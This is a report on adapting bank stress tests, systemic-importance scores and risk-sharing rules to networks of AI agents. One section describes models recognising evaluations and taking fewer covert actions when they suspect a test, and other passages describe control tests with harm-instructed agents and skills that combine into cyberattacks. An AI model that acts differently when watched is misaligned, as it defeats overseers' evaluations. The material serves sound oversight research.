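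The estimates are of little use for judging today's agents. Meng and Chen infer the share of institutions using AI from growing similarity among institutions' reported shareholdings, and their main comparison ends in 2022. Average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in 2017–22, on a scale where identical portfolios score 1. The rise is statistically significant, but something other than AI may have caused part of it. The proposal also does not specify how severe the misleading signal should be or what result would count as failure.

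The two simulations disagree about remedies partly because they model different markets. Meng and Chen's has a single risky asset, so correlated views always push the whole market the same way, and reducing the correlation helps. Kohli's agents can move between 20 shares, so reducing the correlation has little effect on total selling. Slower trading made matters worse in Meng and Chen's simulation because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them, while in Kohli's it spread out forced sales. An official test would have to include both several assets and traders who might stop dealing, or its recommendations could depend on what its designers left out.

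### Checking bottom-up and top-down estimates against each other

The bottom-up and top-down estimates that supervisors make for banks can also be made for agent networks. In Nagaraj and Lee's version, the bottom-up estimate adds up what each agent could do under stress and how much of that containment would prevent. The top-down estimate predicts the network's total risk from a few observable drivers, such as how often attacks occur, how concentrated the foundation models are, how many steps agents take between human checks, and how freely they can message one another.

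Nagaraj and Lee prove that the best possible top-down estimate matches the bottom-up one exactly only if the drivers contain all the information relevant to it. Otherwise,

variance of bottom-up risk = variance explained by the drivers + unexplained variance

In one example, three observed drivers contribute a variance of 1.74 and random noise contributes 0.09, so the drivers explain 95% of the total variance (1.74/1.83). Adding a hidden source of risk with a variance of 1.44 lowers that share to 53% (1.74/3.27). A large unexplained share is therefore a reason for the operator to look for something missing from the drivers, perhaps a shared tool or an unrecorded link between agents.

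Close agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than Nagaraj and Lee suggest. If the operator does not know about a link, the bottom-up estimate will leave it out too, so the two estimates can agree while both are wrong. Actual incidents are needed as a third check. A gap between the estimates does not show whether the missing factor is a shared flaw, contagion or agents copying one another.

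### Searching backwards from failure

Nagaraj and Lee consider reverse stress tests especially important for AI agents because nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance. An agent may combine tools in a way its developer never considered, and an attacker will look for cases the tests left out.

Such a search could begin with their measures. The agent in their earlier example has a normal reach of 1 and containment worth 1.5. If stress leaves only 40% of the containment working, the agent can do more harm than the controls can stop once its active reach exceeds 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The operator would then look for events that could both weaken the controls that much and activate that much reach. For example, a flood of requests might overwhelm human reviewers while agents use permissions they normally leave idle.

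Contagion reaches the failure point when the branching ratio is one, meaning that each affected agent passes the problem on to one other agent on average. If technical links already give a network a ratio of 0.8, persuasion between agents has to add only 0.2 to reach that point, provided that a persuaded agent can pass the problem on through both technical links and persuasion. Testers then search for conditions that would make agents more persuadable.

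Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, in which AI agents generally copied others less than human professionals did, suggests some possible stress-test scenarios. When the experimenters swapped the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad, about a quarter of decisions became outright errors, although the stated probabilities had not changed. Telling the agents to maximise profit also made them follow the crowd more. Nagaraj and Lee suggest repeating the experiment with less time, conflicting information or a higher penalty for being wrong alone, to see whether agents copy one another more under stress.

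A reverse test can miss failures that its designers did not define. It also produces many scenarios that are possible but very unlikely, so someone has to judge which ones are worth protecting against.

### When models recognise a test

A bank stress test examines loans that the bank has already made and cannot change for the test. A test of an AI model measures how the model behaves during the test, so a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use.

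Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts against its developer's intentions.

The tests might reveal little if the model behaved differently because it suspected a test, though the figure does not show that it did. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of test cases. If it misbehaves in 0.4% of all test cases, it misbehaves in 0.4/4, or 10%, of the cases where it does not suspect a test. The 0.4% rate may still be an accurate forecast if the model is just as suspicious during real work. Forecasting its behavior therefore also requires measuring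 how often it suspects a test during real work.

Experiments suggest that models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models were less likely to take covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. This is a particular problem for a population of agents, because copies of one model are likely to notice the same clues. Testing a thousand copies will therefore not average out the error as it would if their suspicions were independent.

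Operators can make tests more like real work by continuing recorded tasks from the middle, with real files and messages, and replacing only the tools that could cause harm. Small unannounced drills in a live network would be even harder to recognise as tests, but they could disrupt real work. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to try to make it less likely to treat a task as a test, then measure how its behaviour changes. However, the alteration may have other effects, so the altered model may not accurately represent the original.

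For some questions, it matters less whether a model detects that it is being tested. A model that detects the test still cannot read a file made unavailable by an outage, and it may still accept a plausible but false document. Tests of common exposure may therefore be more reliable than tests of whether agents will deliberately break rules.

An operator can test how a network handles deliberate rule-breaking by assuming it happens, as bank supervisors do with loan losses. The operator replaces some agents with ones instructed to cause harm, then checks whether permissions, review and shutdown limit the damage. This shows whether the network could withstand misbehavior, but not how likely the agents are to misbehave. The substitute agents have to be at least as capable as the real ones, or the controls will look stronger than they are.

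### Central banks on AI agents in 2026

Central bankers have described a danger similar to the one seen in the simulations. At the European Central Bank's forum in June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents trained in similar ways could "amplify volatility in stress" by reacting alike to a shock (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also raised concerns about pressure on liquidity as agents spread through payments, trading and investment services, according to Business Quarter.

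Cook (2026), who chairs the Federal Reserve Board's committee on financial stability, took a more mixed view in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*. Cook noted that AI-driven trading might become more correlated and that models might collude, but also cited Hansen and Lee's experiment as a sign that AI agents could reduce asset bubbles by following the crowd less than people do. The speech did not mention the errors caused by swapped colours or the effect of instructions to maximise profit, both of which weaken that hope.

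When Michael Barr warned in November about faster bank runs, major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation, according to EconoTimes. Barr also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, so a stress test of trading agents would still examine a possible future market.

In the same report, European Central Bank vice-president Boris Vujčić focused on investment in AI companies, dependence on a few technology suppliers, and cyberattacks. The forced sales he described would come from funds that own AI-related assets, not from AI agents managing portfolios. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, had already identified concentration and correlated behaviour as risks in a 2024 report that Kohli cites.

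Reed and colleagues note that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. In October, the Bank of England was still considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

The Bank has since confirmed a narrower plan in its November *Financial Stability Report*. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 operational resilience test, which examines how firms would cope with sophisticated cyber incidents and disrupted services. A separate exercise will examine how authorities coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once. In these plans, AI is a source of attacks on financial firms. Neither exercise, as described, would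 test whether a population of trading or deposit-moving agents would all sell together in a market shock.

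## Scoring institutions and dividing up the risk between them

A supervisor who has estimated the risk of a whole system still has to decide what each member must do about it. Bank supervisors mostly rely on a score calculated from figures that banks report, without modeling how losses spread. Economists have also proposed estimating the system's total risk and dividing it among the members. Researchers have begun to adapt these ideas to AI. The EU and the UK already single out some AI models and technology suppliers for extra duties.

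### The Basel Committee's score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores the world's largest banks every year on how much damage each bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. The score combines 13 indicators in five categories, each weighted 20%. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of about 75 large banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a 1% share earns 100 points. The following bank is invented.

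| Category | What it covers | Bank's share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 3% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms | 4% | 400 |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody and other services that rivals would struggle to take over | 5% | 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 3% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and debts | 2% | 200 |

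The bank's score is the average of the five, or 340. Banks that score at least 130 points have to hold extra capital, and the amount rises in steps with the score.

| Score | Extra capital, % of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0 |
| 230–329 | 1.5 |
| 330–429 | 2.0 |
| 430–529 | 2.5 |
| 530–629 | 3.5 |

This bank therefore needs a 2% capital surcharge. The surcharge is based on expected damage, which is the probability that a bank fails times the harm its failure would do. If one bank's failure would do twice as much harm as another's, the first bank should hold enough capital to make its failure half as likely.

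The score is simple to calculate and check, but it leaves out much of what makes a system dangerous. Two banks with the same investments score no higher than two with different ones. The score also measures each bank only relative to the others. If every bank doubled in size and complexity, no score would change, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the whole system is becoming riskier.

### Shrinking at the year end

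Most of the indicators describe a bank on the last day of its financial year. Suppose the bank in the example cancels some derivatives in December and its complexity points fall from 300 to 240. Its score falls to 328 and its surcharge to 1.5%. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs $5 billion less capital, and it can rebuild the positions in January.

Banks appear to cut activity at the year end to lower their systemic-importance scores. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities then, and that the cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik found similar behaviour in supervisory data on EU banks. These cuts can distort the ranking of banks as well as lower their scores, and may make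 some services scarce in late December.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. In the example, a one-month cut of 60 points would then lower the complexity category by only 5 points and the score by 1.

A score based on a single reporting date would be even easier to manipulate for AI agents than for banks, because a company can withdraw an agent's permissions in seconds and restore them the next day. Using an average would help less than it does with banks, because an agent with broad access for just one day can do lasting harm. A supervisor might therefore prefer to score the widest access the agent had during the year.

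### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

In 2003 Borio left open how to estimate each institution's contribution to systemic risk. Several years later he, Tarashev and Tsatsaronis proposed using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. If institutions join the system one at a time, an institution's Shapley value is the risk it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

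Suppose agents A, B and C can cause a harm of 10, but only if A works with B or C. For example, A might hold the password to a payment system, while B and C can each write the fraudulent instruction.

| Order of joining | Agent that makes the harm possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the dangerous combination in four of the six orders, so its share is 4/6 of 10, or 6.67. B and C each do so once and get 1.67. Borio had earlier suggested using marginal contributions, which would give A 10 and the others zero, because removing A prevents the whole harm but removing B or C alone prevents nothing. A supervisor might then ignore B and C, although removing both would also prevent the harm.

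Shapley values always add up to the total risk, whereas marginal contributions may not. For the earlier pair of banks with separate investments, marginal contributions left £40 million of the £120 million unattributed. Each bank adds £80 million if it joins first and £40 million if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, £60 million.

Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis applied the rule to hypothetical banking systems. A bank's share depended on its size, its own riskiness and its exposure to shocks that hit every bank, and each factor increased the effect of the others. A bank's share also grew faster than its size. These results are a reason to doubt scores that just add up separate indicators, such as the Basel score.

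### What the Shapley value costs and assumes

Calculating the shares exactly requires knowing the harm for every subset of members. Twenty members have about a million subsets, and 30 have about a billion, so researchers usually estimate the shares from a random sample of orders. In the three-agent example, 1,000 random orders would put the estimate of A's share within about 0.3 of the true value 95% of the time. For a network of 100 agents, 1,000 orders involve up to 100,000 subsets. If the operator has to run each subset 50 times to measure how often it fails, the estimate takes up to 5 million runs.

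The operator also has to choose what replaces a missing agent, as when re-running recorded failures, but here the choice affects every subset. If the operator removes an agent and leaves a gap, the network may stop, and the agent will then seem responsible for all the harm the network could do. A replacement with the same weakness would again hide the agent's contribution.

Copying AI agents can also distort how the risk is divided. If the harm requires both A and B, each gets a share of 5. Suppose B's owner replaces it with 99 identical copies, any one of which can cause the harm with A. The copies' combined share falls to 0.1 and A's rises to 9.9, although the network is no safer. A supervisor would have to identify the copies and treat them as one member.

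Shares that add up to the total may also give some members the wrong incentive. If A's owner pays A's share of 6.67, it has no financial reason to spend 8 on a control that would prevent the harm of 10. Charging A the full 10 would solve that, but then either B and C would owe nothing or the charges would exceed the harm.

Ararat and Feinstein note that researchers have paid much less attention to dividing systemic risk than to measuring it. They propose another rule, in which banks compete to lower their capital requirements, provided the system as a whole stays acceptably safe. They prove when this competition has a stable outcome and when it has only one. A single outcome is less arbitrary, but that doesn't make it fair, because each bank's requirement depends on how little capital the others can hold.

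### Mehta's score for AI models

The most direct adaptation of the Basel approach to AI is a proposal by Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. It covers advanced models that AI companies use internally for research, testing and production, because these are often more capable than the released versions and face less regulation. Each model gets a score for how far the damage could spread if it misbehaved:

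score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of operations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the sector.

Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so its reach is 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, the supervisor instead uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The score roughly doubles to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and passes the threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier, so companies that hide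 information face tighter requirements.

Two further measures describe how well the company has tested the model. One counts the hours experts have spent attacking it, with less weight for testers who are not independent or have limited access. In the example, 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588 after weighting, below the required 1,000. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. All these thresholds are illustrative.

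Like the Basel surcharge, Mehta's requirements also depend on the institution. They would be stricter for laboratories designated as systemically important AI institutions, meaning those whose failure or compromise would have serious effects across the sector. They would also tighten when the sector's capabilities were growing unusually fast, much as bank supervisors can demand more capital during a credit boom.

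Mehta expects companies to game the scores and borrows a defence from banking. Banks that calculate risk-weighted assets with their own models can choose favourable assumptions, so under the final Basel III rules the result cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits.

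### Why adding up scores is not enough

Mehta's system-wide figure is the sum of the scores for individual models, so two models with scores of 3 × 10²⁵ each add up to 6 × 10²⁵ whether or not they share a weakness. In the three-agent example, scoring each agent separately would not show that A is dangerous only in combination with B or C. Mehta deals with connections outside the score, through a central coordinator that would look for warning signs such as the same attack working against models at two companies. The coordinator would also track shared training data, cloud providers, software tools and staff who move between companies. Mehta concedes that the measurements needed for this do not yet exist.

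The total could also fail to reflect a large rise in the damage AI could do. Because the scales are relative, no reach score would change if every model's reach doubled. A company's score could even fall because a competitor had released a more widely used model. Training compute is an absolute quantity, but it is only a rough guide to capability, because better training methods let developers get more from the same compute.

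In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, covering the 99% loss takes $2,245 for a single agent. For a group of 256 independent agents, it takes only $153 per agent, because their bad days rarely coincide. If the 256 agents share a foundation model, the figure is $782 per agent. Adding up single-agent figures overstates what both groups need, and gives them the same total even though the group with the shared model needs about five times as much protection as the other.

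### Controls in place of capital

In Mehta's proposal, a high score leads to operational controls instead of extra capital requirements. The company in the example would have to restrict the agent's network access, suspend its ability to write to the software pipeline, stop adding users and tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. This partly answers Nagaraj and Lee's objection that AI harm has no equivalent of capital, because suspending a permission can prevent irreversible harm.

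It does not solve the problem of units. A bank's capital and its risk-weighted assets are both sums of money, so a supervisor can compare them and say whether the bank has enough capital. A supervisor can't compare 588 hours of testing with a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵ in this way, because they have different units. Mehta's thresholds are judgements about which controls seem appropriate at each level, and no calculation shows that those controls would contain the harm. Mehta acknowledges a danger of false assurance and wants pilot exercises to test the measures before anyone relies on them.

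Nagaraj and Lee propose finding all the combinations of controls that would keep each type of harm within its limit, then choosing the cheapest, rather than relying on a single number. They tested this on a simulated customer service agent with two controls, human review and measures that make actions reversible or limit their reach. About 53% of the combinations they tried were acceptable, falling to 38% when the attacker was 1.5 times as strong. Below a certain level of review, no amount of reversibility was enough, because it could not undo an irrevocable payment.

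The result also depended on the measure of financial loss. Many combinations passed a $2,500 limit on 99% value-at-risk, but none passed the same limit on expected shortfall. The controls had made the largest losses rarer but no smaller, and value-at-risk largely leaves out the size of those losses. A supervisor who copied this method would have to make such choices openly, whereas a single score can hide them.

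### Probability, severity and reach

Nagaraj and Lee also propose a different product, based on how banks estimate the expected loss on a loan. A bank multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount outstanding. For an agent, the equivalent is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

If each step an agent takes has a probability h of going wrong, the probability that at least one of T steps goes wrong is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.4%, this is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24, so doubling the number of steps between reviews nearly doubles the probability. Severity is the size of the harm times the share of it that nobody can detect and repair in time. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems the agent can affect, including through permissions it does not normally use.

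Mehta's score corresponds mainly to reach, since it measures how far damage could spread and leaves the probability to the testing requirements. Nagaraj and Lee's version has the advantage that it can be checked against losses. Its main weakness is that multiplying the average of each factor gives too low an answer when the factors rise together. Suppose that in nine episodes out of ten each of the three factors is 1, and in the tenth each is 3. Each factor averages 1.2, and the product of the averages is about 1.7. But in nine episodes the harm is 1, and in the tenth it is 27, so the true average is 3.6, about 2.1 times as much.

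An attack on an agent can make these factors rise together, because it makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from reviewers and gives the attacker access to more systems. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, of which about 3% came under attack. Multiplying the factors' averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775, or 2.12 times as much. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The numbers are illustrative, but multiplying averages underestimates the loss whenever the factors rise together.

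Mehta's score could have the same error if autonomy and reach increase together under attack. Using the upper ends of the ranges doubled the score in the example, but this was to account for incomplete disclosure. A company that disclosed everything would lose that margin, even though its agent's autonomy and reach could still rise together. It would be safer to score each agent separately in normal conditions and under attack, then average the two scores, weighted by how common attacks are.

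### Designation under EU and UK law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, including how many businesses use it. Mehta calls this the closest existing precedent for designating important AI institutions. Reed and colleagues explain that the developer of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, guard against misuse and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

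Unlike in finance, "systemic risk" in the Act means large-scale harm from a highly capable model, which could come from one model acting alone. The compute threshold also doesn't depend on a model's autonomy or reach. Mehta's hypothetical research agent used 30 times the threshold, and a model of that size would exceed it even if locked in a test environment. A small model running in a million connected agents would fall below it, unless the Commission made a separate decision. According to Mehta, tools that a company builds only for its own use are largely outside the Act.

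The UK looks instead at how much the financial system depends on a supplier. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) lists the first four companies, which came under the regime on 13 July 2026. They are the cloud providers Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

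UK regulators can collect information from these companies and make rules for them, but only for the services the financial system depends on. Financial Reporter's *FCA and Bank of England agree new rules for third parties* lists the main duties, which include testing the services' resilience and reporting major incidents.

None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but noted that the government might need to add specific AI firms later. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England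 and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of those systems. That figure measures dependence on outside suppliers in general, not on any one developer.

The UK approach is closer to the financial meaning of systemic risk because it assesses how many firms one failure would affect. But its rules centre on interruptions to a service, such as outages and cyberattacks, and on recovery from them. They would be harder to apply to a foundation model that keeps running while it gives thousands of agents the same bad advice.

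### Who should bear the score

Basel scores a bank as a whole rather than each of its trading desks, because the bank owns the capital and controls the desks. With AI agents, ownership and control are often divided. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which one company develops the model, another adapts it for a particular industry, and a third uses it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the company using it knows the purpose but may not know the weaknesses. Some risks arise only from the combination of weaknesses and use, so nobody in the chain sees them in advance.

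The result depends on what is scored. In the three-agent example, suppose B and C run on the same foundation model and A runs on another.

| What the supervisor scores | Shares of the harm of 10 |
|---|---|
| Agents | A 6.67, B 1.67, C 1.67 |
| Foundation models | A's model 5, the model behind B and C 5 |
| Links | A to B 5, A to C 5 |

Scoring agents understates the importance of the model behind B and C. The two agents have a combined share of 3.33, but without their model there would be no harm. Scoring the links instead draws attention to the messages that make the harm possible. The operator has to block both links, since blocking one leaves the other open. But a link cannot pay a charge or apply a control, so the supervisor still has to assign responsibility to the company at one end or the companies at both.

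Responsibility for an agent's risk should usually start with the company that runs it, which chooses the agent's permissions, decides how often people review its work and can shut it down. Reed and colleagues would keep that company primarily responsible and give its suppliers duties according to their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By those criteria, the developer should be responsible for the risk created when many companies rely on the same model. A bank with ten agents cannot know that 5,000 other companies use that model, and has little reason to care. The developer knows how many customers it has, and only it can delay an update for all of them.

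A split of this kind would fit existing UK practice. The government says financial firms remain responsible for risks from their suppliers, even where regulators also oversee the supplier. The FCA has gone further for some agent products, and the companies that build them may have to answer to it directly. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a technology company cannot avoid needing authorisation by calling itself a provider. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest.

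### The records a supervisor would need

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, identifies five properties that determine how agents affect a market: how much they can do without approval, how varied they are, how closely their actions are connected, how concentrated their suppliers are, and how much supervisors can see. These properties are parts of a theoretical model, and Gong has not tested the whole model on data. Measuring the properties would require records now spread among many companies.

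| Record | What it would show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agents, with owner, purpose, model version and permissions | Autonomy, reach and identical copies | Companies that run the agents |
| Training compute, test results and known weaknesses | The developer's part of the score | Model developers |
| Number of customers and agents per model or cloud region | Common exposure | Developers and cloud providers |
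| Messages, tasks, files and payments between agents | Links and possible contagion | Companies at either end, and the platforms between them |
| Review capacity, and tests of roll-back and shutdown | Whether controls would work under stress | Companies that run the agents |
| Incidents and near misses, with the resulting losses | Probability and severity | Whoever noticed, if anyone recorded them |

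The register would be the easiest place to begin. Nagaraj and Lee suggest adapting the model inventories that banks already keep, and grouping agents by autonomy, reach and how easily their actions can be reversed. The records of links would be the hardest to collect because, as with loans between banks, each company sees only its own side. A supervisor could match the two sides only if every agent kept the same identifier across platforms.

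UK supervisors currently rely partly on surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth survey by the Bank and the FCA. A survey can show how widely firms use AI, but not which agent sent what to which other agent, or when. The need for such detail is growing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers, and cites recent incidents as evidence that groups of agents are hard to control.

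Companies also have reasons not to keep good records. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring can produce evidence that a regulator later uses against the company, while a company that monitors little can plausibly say it did not know. Mehta's rule that missing information raises the score would penalize ignorance. It would work best for records the supervisor knows should exist, such as a list of permissions, and less well for incidents that nobody outside the company has heard about.

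Collecting all this in one place could let a government spy on AI companies or put pressure on them. Mehta would limit reports to evidence about capabilities and security, and exclude model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and user data. The law would penalise any other use of the reports, and the arrangement would expire unless legislators renewed it. Excluding user data would also remove some of what a contagion model needs, because messages between agents often contain it. A supervisor could instead ask for the time, sender, recipient and type of each message, but not its content. This would be enough to map the links between agents, but not to tell which messages carried something harmful.

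## Whether the same measures can gauge what a network can do

A supervisor would learn mostly about harm from the records described so far. A network's ability on a task is the share of its attempts that succeed, and some of the financial tools fail badly at measuring this.

### Three specialists who each score zero

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* names a cyberattack as something agents might achieve by combining abilities that are harmless on their own (*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) takes the example from earlier work). Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of server takes three skills: finding a flaw in its software, writing a program that exploits the flaw, and getting the program past the server's defences. Agents A, B and C each have one of these skills. A tester gives each agent 100 servers to attack alone, and each fails on all 100. When the three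 work together, each does its own part correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, so

team's ability = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

The agents' separate records don't show what they can do together. A correlation compares how two agents' results vary from task to task, but these results never vary, so the formula divides zero by zero. The conditional failure rate adds no information either, because B fails on 100% of the servers where A fails and on 100% of servers overall. No other statistic computed from these records would help, because three agents with none of the skills would have the same records and a joint ability of zero.

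Suppose the tester adds 100 exercises in each separate skill, and each agent completes 90 in its own skill and none in the others. Over all 400 tasks, the correlation between any two agents' results is now −0.29. This would reassure a supervisor worried about correlated failure, since the agents have different weaknesses. But the supervisor couldn't tell from the correlation whether any task combines the agents' skills, because a translator, a chess player and a tax adviser could produce the same figure.

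*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models how skills combine, using a list of abilities and a list of rules, each stating that certain abilities together produce another. To find what a group can do, one pools its members' abilities and applies the rules until nothing new appears. If a dangerous ability requires two others and each agent has only one of them, the agents are safe alone but unsafe together. This cannot happen when every rule needs only one ability, because the group can then do only what some member could already do alone.

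Rules with several inputs seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks. But the tasks were ordinary, so this figure doesn't estimate how often harmless skills combine into dangerous ones. Spera works for a company that has a provisional patent on the method.

Checking one group against the rules is quick. Checking whether a dangerous combination is minimal, meaning that removing any one ability makes it safe, is also quick, since one can remove each ability in turn and apply the rules again. Spera is mistaken in claiming that this is computationally hard. Listing all the minimal combinations can take too long, however. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and each has two possible sources, there are over a million combinations. A more basic limit is that somebody has to write the rules, and they will not include a combination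 that nobody has thought of.

### Why ability behaves differently from loss

A bank's owners can lose no more than the capital they have in it, so the banks' total capital is a ceiling on what all the owners can lose. The specialists' individual abilities add up to zero, but together they can do more than that.

CoVaR and marginal expected shortfall also describe the system when something has gone wrong, whereas the three specialists are dangerous only when all of them succeed. A tail measure of ability would therefore have to be based on a network's best runs, which can matter more than its average. An attacker may need only one success, and a network that breaks into a server in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts.

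Relying on past outcomes is also a problem, because no log contains the 73% if A, B and C have never worked together. A tester can find that figure only by running them together.

### Joint failures of banks and of firms

*Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) compares the damage when two members of a system fail together with the sum of the damage when each fails alone. For banks, it measures damage with DebtRank. In a reconstructed network of 19 banks, no pair did more damage together than the sum of the two separate failures. DebtRank is linear except that it caps each bank's loss at its own capital and lets each bank pass on losses only once, and both rules can only reduce the total.

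The earlier three-bank DebtRank example shows the effect. A's failure costs the other banks 23% of the system's value, and B's costs the others 20%. If A and B fail together, the loss beyond their own capital is 20%, not the sum of 43%, because neither has any capital left to lose from the other's failure.

A measure of ability with this property could never give a group a higher score than the sum of its members' scores. The three specialists each score 0, so as a group they could not score above 0.

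The property is specific to DebtRank rather than true of banks in general. In Gai and Kapadia's model, two failures can bring down a bank that would have survived either one alone.

For supply chains, the same paper reports the opposite of the DebtRank result. Fialkowski and colleagues used tax records to map trade between 86,385 firms in Ecuador, then simulated how much national output would fall if particular firms stopped working. The most extreme pair was two metal repair firms, with 94.3% and 2.4% of their industry's sales. If each failed alone, the two losses would add up to 0.36% of output. If both failed at once, output would fall by 94%, about 257 times as much.

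The jump comes from how the model treats replacement. It scales the damage from a failed supplier by

supplier's sales / sales of firms in its industry that are still working

When the small firm fails alone, this is 2.4/97.6, or about 2.5%, and its customers find another supplier. When the large firm has failed too, it is 2.4/3.3, or about 73%, and one of the small firm's customers, a company on which most of the economy depends, also stops. The 94% is probably too high, because the model leaves out imports, stocks of goods and price changes, and gives firms no time to adapt.

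Even a measure that captures such jumps in loss would not identify the specialists. The two repair firms are substitutes, so losing both is far worse than losing either. The specialists are complements, so the team loses its whole 73% when any one of them is removed and loses no more when all three are. The ratio that Fialkowski and colleagues use, joint damage divided by the sum of the individual damages, would be 73/219, or one third, which suggests that the three hardly matter as a group. A search for dangerous joint failures will find agents that can replace one another, but the tester has to add agents instead of removing them to find agents that complement one another.

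### How far single-agent results predict a team's

Real teams of agents do not combine their skills as neatly as the specialists do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every set-up had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, for single agents and for teams in which one agent coordinates the others.

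| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 28 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 62 |

Single agents did about equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but using a team nearly doubled the score on financial analysis and lowered it on command-line tasks. Financial analysis divides naturally, with one agent reading the news, another the company filings and a third looking at operations. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before, and the coordinator created needless jobs, such as checking an inventory every agent could already see.

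Kim, Gu and colleagues then tried to predict the success rates statistically. A model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% of the variation in configurations held out of the fit. Adding measurements of how the team coordinated, and then the single agent's score on the task, left this at 36%. The full formula, with 20 parameters, reached 37%, but it picked the best of the five set-ups in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. Predicting success rates on a benchmark left out entirely proved difficult, and a supervisor worried about a new kind of dangerous task would have to make that sort of prediction.

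The most robust pattern was that teams add less where single agents already do well. Extra agents tended to make results worse when a single agent's success rate was above roughly 45%. This is not very reassuring, because single agents still mostly fail at the dangerous tasks that matter most, and a team has the most room to help on those tasks.

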